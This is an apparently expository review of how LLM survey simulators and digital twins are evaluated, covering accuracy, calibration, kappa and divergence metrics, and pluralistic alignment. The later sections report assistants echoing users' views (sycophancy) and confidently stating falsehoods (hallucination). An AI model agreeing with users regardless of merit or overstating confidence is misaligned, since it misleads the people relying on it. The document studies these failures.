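Given only demographics, one of the strongest models of 2026 barely beat always guessing the most common answer. Chen and colleagues likewise found no model that predicted individuals better than a demographic table. The interview clearly improved predictions, but survey answers alone worked equally well (69.3%). The comparison with the trees is the most impressive result, because the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the question being predicted and Opus had not.

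The correlations in this study aren't comparable with the mega-study's 0.197, because Peng and colleagues calculated a correlation across people for each question, whereas Park and colleagues originally calculated one across questions for each person. Suppose the average ratings of three statements are 2, 4 and 6, and one person answers 1, 5 and 6. A simulator that answers 2, 4 and 6 for everybody has a correlation of 0.94 with this person's answers, although it can't tell any two people apart. Calculated across people, its correlation would be zero. A high correlation across questions can therefore mean little. In the latest version of Park and colleagues' study, demographic personas had a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as for giving everyone the sample's average.

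### Predicting from earlier answers

Most pollsters don't have two-hour interviews, but many have a panel's answers to earlier surveys. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which has surveyed a random sample of Dutch households for years. They built personas from answers given before 2023 and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same people's later answers. Each of the two tasks used 500 people, chosen partly because they had answered many questions, which probably favoured the models.

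On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 with no information about the person matched 47.8% of answers exactly. It matched 50.7% with 34 background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's past answers plus the most relevant ones in full. The best combination, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched 53.6%. The no-information baseline shows how much the personal information added, but it is easier to beat than a baseline that predicts the panel's most common answer to each question, which would use real responses to that question.

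The distribution of answers improved far more than the individual matches. GPT-5.4's average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers fell from 0.530 to 0.306. Personal details at least make the model's answers more varied, which can bring the totals closer to the real ones even when the answers are matched to the wrong people, as with the town's shuffled answers. Jia and colleagues also clustered people by their answers and did the same with the personas. In most settings, the two groupings agreed no more than they would by chance.

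Predictions most often matched people's answers on questions where most people agree and for respondents with common patterns of answers, as one would expect if a model relies on the typical answer. A simulator's reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on which questions its developer chooses to include.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added the comparison with statistical models. It used a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's January 2024 election. Each model was given five demographic facts about a person and 28 of their answers, and had to predict their answers to 14 other questions. The statistical models had the advantage of training on other respondents' answers to those 14 questions. The dispersion ratio below uses standard deviations.

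| Method | Exact matches | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% | – |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Ku and colleagues emphasize that the best language model, Qwen, achieved roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. Always guessing the most common answer to each question achieves 80% of the forest's accuracy, and the models could do this without knowing anything about Taiwan because the prompts included the population's distribution of answers. Qwen closed 47% of the gap between that baseline and the forest. The survey did not question respondents a second time, so it is unclear how far any method could exceed the forest's accuracy of 58.3%.

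The language models' answers were more varied than the forest's but less accurate. The researchers call this counterintuitive, although best guesses from weak information normally have a narrow spread.

The models predicted which party people thought would best improve welfare about as accurately as the forest did (67.2% against 66.3%). They did worst on Taiwan's central political question, which asks people to place themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification. Their accuracy averaged 23.3%, compared with 56.1% for the forest. Ku and colleagues suggest that the scale is hard to predict, but the forest was much more accurate on the same scale. Two of the three models also spread their answers more widely than people did, and the extra variety didn't make them accurate. Safety training doesn't explain the failure well either, since removing it improved Gemma's accuracy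 on this question and reduced gpt-oss's.

### Do the models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A twin that is right 73% of the time might be right about 73% of the time on every question, or 95% of the time on half of them and 51% on the rest. The second twin is much more useful if its stated probabilities show which questions it is likely to get right. Accuracy and correlation can't show whether they do, and the main results of the mega-study, the LISS study and the Taiwanese study all concern single answers rather than probabilities.

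A few researchers have scored models' probabilities against individuals' answers. In 2025, Ahnert and colleagues used the Brier score to test open-weight models. Probabilities that the models stated in words were the best calibrated, while internal token probabilities were poorly calibrated for most models. Meister and colleagues found the same order for population distributions, so the output format seems to matter both for predicting individuals' answers and for matching populations. In Chen and colleagues' study, stated probabilities scored worse than a demographic table.

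Small models can be badly overconfident about individuals. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports a test on real users' "likes" in Luxembourgish. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a simple baseline built from each user's own past behaviour. When the model was wrong, it gave its answer a probability of 72% on average. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% every time. Its probabilities were off by 20 percentage points on average, which adds at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the score, nearly all of the gap between the two scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was right 68.7% of the time, but the paper gives no calibration figures for it.

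A raw Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends largely on how divided people are. Wu and Xiao therefore reported how much Jev's score improved on a control chosen for each comparison. Park and colleagues did something similar with Opus 5.5, asking it for a probability for every option for 200 participants and comparing the Brier score of its forecasts with that of the sample's own distribution of answers. This is the right test for a digital twin, but they included it only as a supplementary analysis in an appendix. The prominent figures for digital twins are still the percentages of single-answer predictions that were correct.

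### Can richer data and training close the gap?

Peng and colleagues expect readers to object that the technology will improve. The best evidence for this objection comes from Park and colleagues, who raised Opus 5.5's accuracy by 12.4 points by adding interviews and survey answers to the demographics. They also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and answers, raising its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, within five points of the retest. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the training didn't make up for missing information about the person.

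Collecting this information can also cost less than it sounds. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The mega-study's twins also had rich records, but these barely improved their accuracy. The models were older, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. In the original version of Park and colleagues' study, predictions reached 85% of the retest accuracy with interviews and about 70% with demographics. With Opus 5.5, the figures are 87% and 76%, a modest gain for two years of progress, although the set of scored questions may have changed.

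A likelier reason is how closely the record relates to the new question. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and give some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. Two hours of talk about family, work and politics reveal a lot about how someone will answer a general social survey, whereas personality scores and logic puzzles reveal much less about whether they would accept an algorithm that screens job applicants.

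The two fine-tuning results fit this explanation. Park and colleagues trained Qwen on other participants' answers to the target questions, and its predictions improved. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 questions and tested it on new ones, where it did no better than the model without this training. A company could use the first method to fill in answers for people who skipped a survey, but not to predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

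Rich records also helped much less with behaviour than with opinions. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. The error was 0.28 for giving everyone the sample's average and 0.21 for the retest. The fine-tuned models had lower errors, 0.24 and 0.25, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

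## How do evaluations confuse the two standards?

A study that reported only the average error in Park and colleagues' economic games would rank first their fine-tuned models that behave nearly uniformly, although a simulated population in which everyone behaves alike can't show how people differ. Researchers can easily make this kind of mistake because they often use the same words, and sometimes the same formulas, for both standards.

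### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Machine-learning researchers usually call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers who study disagreement use the word for a model whose probabilities match how often people choose each answer, so that an answer chosen by 70% of people gets a probability of 70%. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in roughly this second sense. It compares a classifier's probabilities with an estimate of how a crowd would vote, and withholds the classifier's answer if the two are far apart.

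Survey statisticians use "calibrate" differently, to mean weighting a sample's respondents until its totals match known figures, such as census counts of men and women. A silicon sample weighted this way will match those figures however bad the model is, so the match is no evidence that the model's other answers are right. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee also write of calibrating a prompt, by which they seem to mean adjusting it using some human answers.

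Matching a model's probabilities to its accuracy is the same as matching them to human frequencies when the evaluator scores each prediction against one person's own answer, as in the rent cap example. The two standards differ when the evaluator first reduces everyone's answers to a single majority label.

### How a perfect forecast can fail a calibration test

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proved that a classifier can predict the exact split of human opinion and still fail the usual calibration test, expected calibration error. This test sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins.

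Suppose that annotators split 60/40 on every item and a classifier reports exactly that. Its favoured answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, while its confidence is 60%. All the predictions fall into one bin, and the error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big| = |1 - 0.6| = 0.4$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. An evaluator would conclude that the classifier is underconfident by 40 points. To pass, it would have to report 100/0, as if the annotators were unanimous.

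Baan and colleagues confirmed the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people chose one of three labels to describe how each pair of sentences is related. An "oracle" that reported the observed vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, so the majority label must have received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a text classifier that matched the majority 74% of the time, had a lower error, 0.14.

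The oracle fails because of the outcome used to score it. If the evaluator used the label of one randomly chosen annotator for each item, the oracle's top answer would be right as often as its confidence implied, and it would pass.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring calibration by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares on each item. The oracle scores zero on this measure. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities with a fitted temperature cut its expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22.

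The proposal works only if many people have judged each item. Surveys often have a single answer per persona, and the total variation distance from a forecast to a single answer is 1 minus the probability the forecast gave that answer. On a question that splits people 60/40, a forecast of 60/40 has an average distance of 0.48, while a forecast of 100/0 has 0.40. With one answer per item, the distance therefore rewards overconfidence, as absolute error does.

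Chen and colleagues found the same effect with Wasserstein distance. They took a table of real answers to the ordered questions in the General Social Survey, grouped by demographic, and scored it as a predictor of each person's answer. The table's single best guess was 0.54 scale steps away on average, while its full distribution was 0.73 steps away. The table contained the same information both times, but it scored worse when its prediction included the disagreement within each group.

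### The cost of correcting confidence against majority labels

Developers who use temperature scaling to correct a model's confidence usually fit the temperature to majority labels. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared this with fitting it to the full distribution of human labels. The nine comparisons covered three image classifiers and three small language models, with each language model tested on two parts of ChaosNLI.

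The temperature fitted to majority labels gave a worse Brier score against the human shares every time than the temperature fitted to those shares. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 on images, where people mostly agree, and 0.045 to 0.134 on text. For DistilBERT, switching to the temperature fitted to human shares improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised the expected calibration error against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. A developer who looked only at calibration error against majority labels would have rejected the temperature that better matched the human shares.

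The choice of data probably also explains some of the gap on text. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary validation data and the other to ChaosNLI items, which the dataset's creators had selected because annotators disagreed about them. The largest language model tested had only 340 million parameters, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Better agreement with a worse distribution

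Huang and Lee tested whether changes to a prompt affect individual predictions and the overall distribution in the same way. They used two questions with 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. The first was whether vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale. The second was how much confidence people had in the federal government to ensure the safety of Covid-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale.

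GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted each person's answers from sex, age, education, income, religion and party. The researchers wrote six prompts, which varied in whether party came first, in the middle or last, and in whether the profile was a casual description addressed to "you" or a formal survey record. They ran each prompt several times between May and October 2026 and kept each model's most common answer for each person.

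They measured individual agreement mainly with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for predictions unrelated to people's answers. They used Wasserstein distance to compare the predicted and actual distributions. Even with the basic prompt, the best model depended on the measure. On vaccine safety, Claude had the highest kappa of the three models (0.32) but also the largest average error (0.97 scale points). It predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

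Huang and Lee made four comparisons between prompts for each model and question, or 24 in total. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose in 23 of them, but only seven increases remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The distance between the distributions changed clearly in 17 comparisons and fell in 15 of those, so agreement and the match between distributions mostly improved together.

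Both exceptions occurred when Claude answered the question about federal oversight with the formal prompt. Averaged over the three positions for party, formal prompts raised Claude's kappa by 0.046 but moved its answers 0.036 scale steps further from the human distribution. This shift is small, equivalent to moving about one answer in 28 by one step. But the other two models moved closer to the human distribution with a formal prompt, so a researcher can't tell from a rise in kappa whether a model's answers have moved closer to the human distribution or further from it.

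A follow-up experiment tested the formal prompt's layout and wording separately. Presenting the profile as a list of labelled fields raised Claude's kappa on this question by 0.063 and reduced the distance by 0.090. The formal wording increased the distance by 0.137 and had no clear effect on kappa. A researcher who checked only kappa would have had little reason to keep the list but drop the formal wording.

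The distribution can also change without a clear change in agreement. When the casual prompt gave income as a bracket instead of an inflation-adjusted amount, GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety moved 0.118 steps further from the human distribution, and Claude's moved 0.132 steps closer. Kappa did not clearly change for either model.

### How kappa can rise while errors grow

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares the mean squared error with the error to be expected if the same predictions had been handed out to people at random. With $Y$ for people's answers and $P$ for the predictions,

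$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{D}, \qquad D = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(P) + (\bar Y - \bar P)^2$$

Kappa can therefore rise because the error falls or because $D$ grows, and spreading the predictions more widely makes $D$ grow. Suppose that human answers have a variance of 1, the averages match, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with people's answers. Stretching the predictions until they are as spread out as the human answers has this effect:

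| Dispersion ratio (standard deviation) | Mean squared error | $D$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Stretching the predictions adds no information about anyone and moves them further from people's answers on average, but it raises kappa by almost half. If the averages match and the correlation is fixed and positive, kappa is highest when the dispersion ratio is 1. So kappa, which researchers report as a measure of individual agreement, also partly measures distribution matching.

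In eight of Huang and Lee's 23 comparisons where kappa rose, the mean squared error rose too. One of the eight is Claude's average result for formal prompts. Its kappa improved even though its individual errors got worse, with mean squared error rising by 0.017, and its distribution also got worse.

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for another three, all on the question about federal oversight. Putting party first in a formal prompt raised its kappa by 0.073 and its squared error by 0.047, while its mean absolute error didn't change. Its predictions had been less varied than people's answers, and the change spread them out. Its agreement with individuals seems to have improved because its answers as a whole looked more like the population's. The split into eight and fifteen uses point estimates without confidence intervals, so the counts could easily differ in another sample.

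### What each metric rewards

Suppose a simulator has the exact distribution of answers for people who fit each description, but no other information about any individual. The table shows which output would get the best expected score on each common metric, and what the metric can fail to detect.

| Metric | Output with the best score | What the metric can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The likeliest answer for each description | Lost variety, wrong totals |
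| Mean absolute error | The median answer for each description | Lost variety, wrong totals |
| Correlation across people | The average for each description, or any rescaling that keeps the same direction | Answers that are all too high or too low, wrong spread |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | The averages, stretched to the human spread | Growing individual errors |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between totals | Any answers with the population's frequencies | Answers matched to the wrong people, how far apart the options are |
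| Wasserstein distance between totals | Any answers with the population's frequencies | Answers matched to the wrong people |
| Log score | The true probabilities for each description | Nothing about the probabilities, but it can't be used for single answers without probabilities |

*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) describes a problem with accuracy, a common measure that scores only a model's most probable answer. A model that matches the human distribution exactly gets the same score as one that gives people's most common answer a probability of 100%. If 40% of people choose that answer, the second model's total variation distance from the human distribution is 0.6.

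Wang, Chen and Wen also show that the worse model can score higher on accuracy. If the one recorded person chose an unusual answer, a model that is certain of that answer scores 1 and the perfect model scores 0. This reversal is due to chance and should disappear when the researcher averages over enough people with the same description, but the tie remains however many people take part.

A simulator can also improve on one measure, correlation or average error, but not the other, as happened with Peng and colleagues' digital twins. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports both because they measure different things.

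Metrics for the same standard can give different results, so choosing the right standard isn't enough. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared model answers with the World Values Survey in six countries and three languages. For LLaMA 3, the correlation between two common measures of fit, mean squared difference and Kullback–Leibler divergence, was only 0.276. The study also found that scoring each question separately overstated the fit, because it ignored how people's answers to different questions are related.

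### How a divergence can make a poor fit look good

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to simulate the staff of security operations centres, who monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. In one test, each model had to reproduce the answers that 20 practitioners had given to an earlier survey about security alarms.

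The researchers scored the fit in two ways. Under 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the models looked close to the practitioners. Under a score based on chi-square divergence, most of them fitted badly, and their ranking changed. Chi-square divergence divides each squared error by the human share of that option:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(p_k - h_k)^2}{h_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the simulated share and $h_k$ the human one. An error on an option that few people chose therefore counts heavily. Some invented splits show how much the choice of score matters:

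| Human split | Simulated split | Total variation distance | $1 - \mathrm{JSD}$ | $1/(1+\chi^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 95/5 | 75/25 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the simulation makes an evenly divided population look nearly unanimous and still scores 0.85, where 1 is perfect. In the second row, it makes a rare opinion five times as common as it really is and scores 0.94. A reader who saw these scores without the splits would probably conclude that the simulation fits well.

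The chi-square score has the opposite weakness. One person is 5% of a sample of 20, so an unusual practitioner can change the score a lot. The divergence is infinite if the simulation uses an option that none of the 20 chose. A second group of 20 practitioners wouldn't get a perfect score either, so their score would be the natural benchmark for the models, whichever divergence the researchers used.

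### Does the right answer win?

Many users of a survey mainly want to know which option is the most popular. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, propose reporting this separately from the distance between distributions. Their method, developed at Amazon, has four parts:

- whether the simulation's most common answer is also the most common among people, with allowance for statistical ties
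- how well the order of all the options matches
- total variation distance
- a chi-square test of whether the two distributions differ at all

In a test on personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, individual questions show why a single score isn't enough. When asked whether they restrict how much sugar they eat, 57% of people gave the first answer, compared with 34% of the personas. The simulation got the most common answer wrong, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 0.03. On spending to solve the problems of big cities, the simulation ranked all three options correctly but gave the most popular one 98% instead of 58%.

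The personas' average distance from the human distributions on the General Social Survey was between 0.31 and 0.38, depending on the data they were based on. A bell curve that ignored the content of the questions did better, at 0.25. But the personas identified the most popular answer on 67% to 77% of the questions, compared with 45% for the bell curve. Łajewska and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, so a poor distribution was to be expected.

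They also reproduced a simulator that another team had fine-tuned on the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning reduced the total variation distance on 82.5% of the questions, but the simulator still predicted the wrong winner on 45.9% of those. A simulator with a lower total variation distance could therefore still badly mislead a client choosing between products.

All four parts of RADIUS depend only on population totals, so shuffling the answers among the personas would leave every score unchanged. Its chi-square test also depends heavily on sample size. On one question with thousands of respondents, the simulation failed despite a distance of only 0.08, and hardly any simulations passed on any question. With 50 respondents, a much worse simulation could pass.

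### Are hallucination and lost variety the same failure?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue for using the word "calibration" more broadly still. They treat several familiar failures as mismatches between what a model produces and what it should match:

| Type of miscalibration | What the model produces | What it should match |
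|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Random draws | A distribution stated in the prompt |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | A range of valid answers | A reference distribution, such as human answers |
| Metacognitive | An estimate of its own competence | How often it succeeds |

GPT-4o's 200 identical answers to a request for a 70/30 split belong in the first row. Hallucination, where a model confidently states falsehoods, belongs in the second, and homogenization, where its answers become too alike, in the third.

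The table is useful because an evaluator must name the target to use it. The targets can conflict, and a single overall calibration score would hide the conflict. Baan and colleagues' oracle matches the human distribution perfectly but still fails if the majority label counts as the correct answer. The targets also conflict on facts that most people get wrong. A simulator of Toubia and colleagues' participants should assign a probability of only about 10% to the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, whereas a model answering for itself should assign it nearly 100%.

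Hu and colleagues consider the objection that these failures have separate causes, such as missing knowledge for hallucination and preference training for lost variety. They reply that separate remedies only treat the symptoms. Looking facts up in a database, for example, reduces false statements but doesn't make the model's confidence more reliable. Here they treat a poor representation of uncertainty as the shared cause, which is more than the rest of their argument supports, since they present the framework as a way to diagnose failures and not as a theory of what causes them. However, they cite evidence that post-training makes confidence less reliable and reduces variety, so a shared cause is plausible for those two failures.

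They also doubt that more capable models will solve the problem, citing 2025 research in which models with up to 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than much smaller ones. That research predates the strongest models of 2026. They respond to a third objection, that users often want one confident answer, by arguing that a developer still needs reliable probabilities to decide when one answer is enough.

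Hu and colleagues want every benchmark to report expected calibration error or a Brier score alongside accuracy, and a measure of variety for open-ended tasks. For survey simulation, the Brier score is the safer choice if researchers calculate it from individual answers rather than majority labels. A measure of variety is useful only with a measure of fit, because random noise also adds variety.

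### What an evaluation should report

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the fit to individuals, to the population and to subgroups separately, always next to predictors that don't use a language model. Huang and Lee add that a change in kappa needs a measure of error and the spread of the predictions beside it. Together with the problems above, this suggests a minimum:

- The exact model, the dates of the runs, the prompt, whether the model returned single answers or probabilities, and the share of replies that the researchers had to discard.
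- For the population, the actual percentages on key questions, a distance between the distributions, the dispersion ratio, and the distance that a second human sample of the same size would have. If the personas don't occur in the population's proportions, the researchers should weight them first.
- For individuals, a proper score for the stated probabilities, calculated from each person's own answer. If the model returned only single answers, accuracy or average error has to do, with a warning that neither measures calibration.
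- For subgroups, the same measures within every group that users are likely to compare. Claude's average error on vaccine safety was 1.62 scale points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which its overall average of 0.97 concealed.
- If users will analyse several answers together, a check that the simulation reproduces the associations between them.

Individual scores also need a strong baseline. On the General Social Survey, Chen and colleagues' demographic table matched the best language model at 58.9% accuracy, but a logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%.

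Researchers should also test a prompt on different answers from the ones they used to choose it. Otherwise the winning prompt may have scored well partly by chance, as Huang and Lee acknowledge about the best prompts in their study. Test results can also become outdated. When Huang and Lee repeated the basic prompt one to two months later under the same model names, GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety had moved 0.085 scale steps closer to the human distribution, and Claude's had moved 0.044 steps further away.

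## Should an AI assistant's own answers be distributed like a population's?

A simulator produces other people's answers, but an assistant also has to give its own, including on questions that divide its users, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars. Developers usually train assistants to give the replies that human raters prefer on average, which treats disagreement among the raters as noise. Pluralistic alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values and views.

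In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three forms of it for language models:

- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer requests, such as a culture or a school of ethics.
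- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Distributional pluralism is distribution matching applied to an assistant's own replies. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that achieves it "well-calibrated" to the population, meaning that it gives each answer as often as the population does.

### From measuring opinions to matching them

The idea grew out of attempts to measure whose opinions models reflect. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew asked its American Trends Panel. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and 60 demographic groups.

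On most topics, the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were further from the public than base models, and their answers moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Telling a model which group to imitate improved the match only modestly.

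*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. On this test, the answers of one of Anthropic's assistants of the time came closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of people in the US chose the economy, as did 48.7% in Turkey and 83.1% in Russia.

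Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer moved its answers in the right direction, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default. When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose the latter. Asking the questions in Russian didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians.

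Santurkar and colleagues didn't propose that developers close these gaps. They presented OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because matching the US public exactly may be undesirable too. Sorensen and colleagues partly disagreed, arguing that developers should often try to increase pluralism as well as measure it. They also found that the post-trained versions of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Gemma gave answers further from the US public's than the base versions did, as one would expect if post-training makes answers less varied.

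### What a comparison with a poll assumes

A poll percentage is the share of people who gave an answer, each of whom may be quite sure of it, while a model's probability describes how one system responds to one prompt. If the model gives an answer 70%, the number could reflect a divided public, uncertainty about which single answer is right, or a tendency to choose whichever option is labeled A. Comparing it with a poll percentage assumes the first explanation, which may be wrong even when the two numbers match.

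The comparison also assumes that a model's multiple-choice answers predict what it says in conversation. Users rarely offer an assistant four options, and an assistant can decline to choose. When Durmus and colleagues let their model explain its answer on sex between unmarried adults, it chose "depends on the situation" and added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgements. Santurkar and colleagues removed refusals before calculating the distribution and reported them separately. Under that procedure, a model with a 95% chance of refusing and a 5% chance of saying yes has an opinion distribution of 100% yes.

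Some of the gap between a model's answers and the public's may come from the output format, since Meister and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters match human answers much less closely than the percentages it states in words. Researchers also wrote and tested these surveys for people, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys have limited validity for language models.

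### One factual question and one value question

On a factual question, only about 10% of Toubia and colleagues' participants knew that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations. For a value question, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical city that may expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

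| Approach | African countries in the UN | Car-free streets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | 54 | All three positions, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable, with an instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first | 54 | A case built on access, probably for exemptions |
| Distributional | 54 in about one reply in ten, a wrong number in the others | "Expand broadly" in 50% of replies, "expand with exemptions" in 30%, "keep current access" in 20% |
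| Calibrated prediction of the fact | 54, with a probability near 100% | Nothing, because no fact settles the question |
| Calibrated prediction of one person's answer | A 10% chance that the person says 54 | 50%, 30% and 20% for an unknown resident, and different figures for one who drives a taxi |

The distributional assistant and the predictor of one person's answer use the same percentages. The predictor reports them, while the assistant uses them to pick one answer at random and presents it as its own. Neither is useful to someone who wants to know how many countries there are.

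The Overton assistant gives a single number only because the question has an established answer, and Sorensen and colleagues intend Overton pluralism for questions that don't. Without that restriction, a popular misconception could count as a reasonable answer, because their definition includes any answer that "significant swaths of the population" agree with.

Questions of fact and questions of value often come mixed together. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that attitudes to vaccination vary with religion and trust in institutions even where the medical evidence is clear. An assistant can report the evidence on a vaccine's safety as settled and still present several views on whether a government should require the vaccine.

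### The case for answering in proportion

If a public splits 70/30 on a question with no correct answer and every copy of an assistant gives the majority's view, each reply is reasonable on its own, but the assistant never gives anyone the view that 30% of people hold. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity. They cite research finding that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

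Listing every view avoids this problem, but Sorensen and colleagues concede that this approach, Overton pluralism, needs long replies and may not suit short ones. A person who asks for one book to read, or a name for a cat, doesn't want a survey of opinion. The case for proportional answers is strongest here, because giving two users different suggestions does little harm, and there is some value in not sending everyone to the same book.

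Sorensen and colleagues support distributional pluralism, but not for everything an assistant does. The uses they list are mostly simulations, such as trying out a survey or modelling a society, and they say its randomness is unwelcome where a developer needs tight control, as in customer support.

### Objections and replies

If two residents ask a distributional assistant about car-free streets, one may hear that the city should expand them and the other that it should leave them alone. Neither learns that the assistant picked its answer at random. Only someone who collects many replies can see that their proportions match the population's.

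*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) develops this objection. People see one reply at a time, usually after revealing something of their own opinion, and assistants trained on human feedback tend to agree with the user. Suppose 60% of users favour a policy, 40% oppose it, and the assistant agrees with everyone. Its replies match the distribution of users' opinions exactly, with a total variation distance of zero, but no user has heard an opposing view from it.

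Vishwarupe and colleagues want an assistant to say when a view is one of several, to point out conflicts between values, and to change its position only for a reason. In a small test on contested questions (198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), both models tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on changing their positions for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good, and that this judgement is open to dispute.

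An assistant that answers proportionally also repeats harmful views as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the assistant to reasonable answers. But if a developer rules out the 20% who want to keep the streets as they are, the remaining shares rescale to 62.5% and 37.5%. These aren't the shares of any actual population, and they depend on the developer's judgement as much as on the public's views.

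If an assistant's answers were distributed like a population's, an opinion that 2% of people hold would appear in only one reply in fifty, however good the arguments for it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that methods which follow public opinion or define what counts as acceptable may silence marginalised groups. They add that some communities, particularly indigenous ones, don't want developers to collect their opinions for AI.

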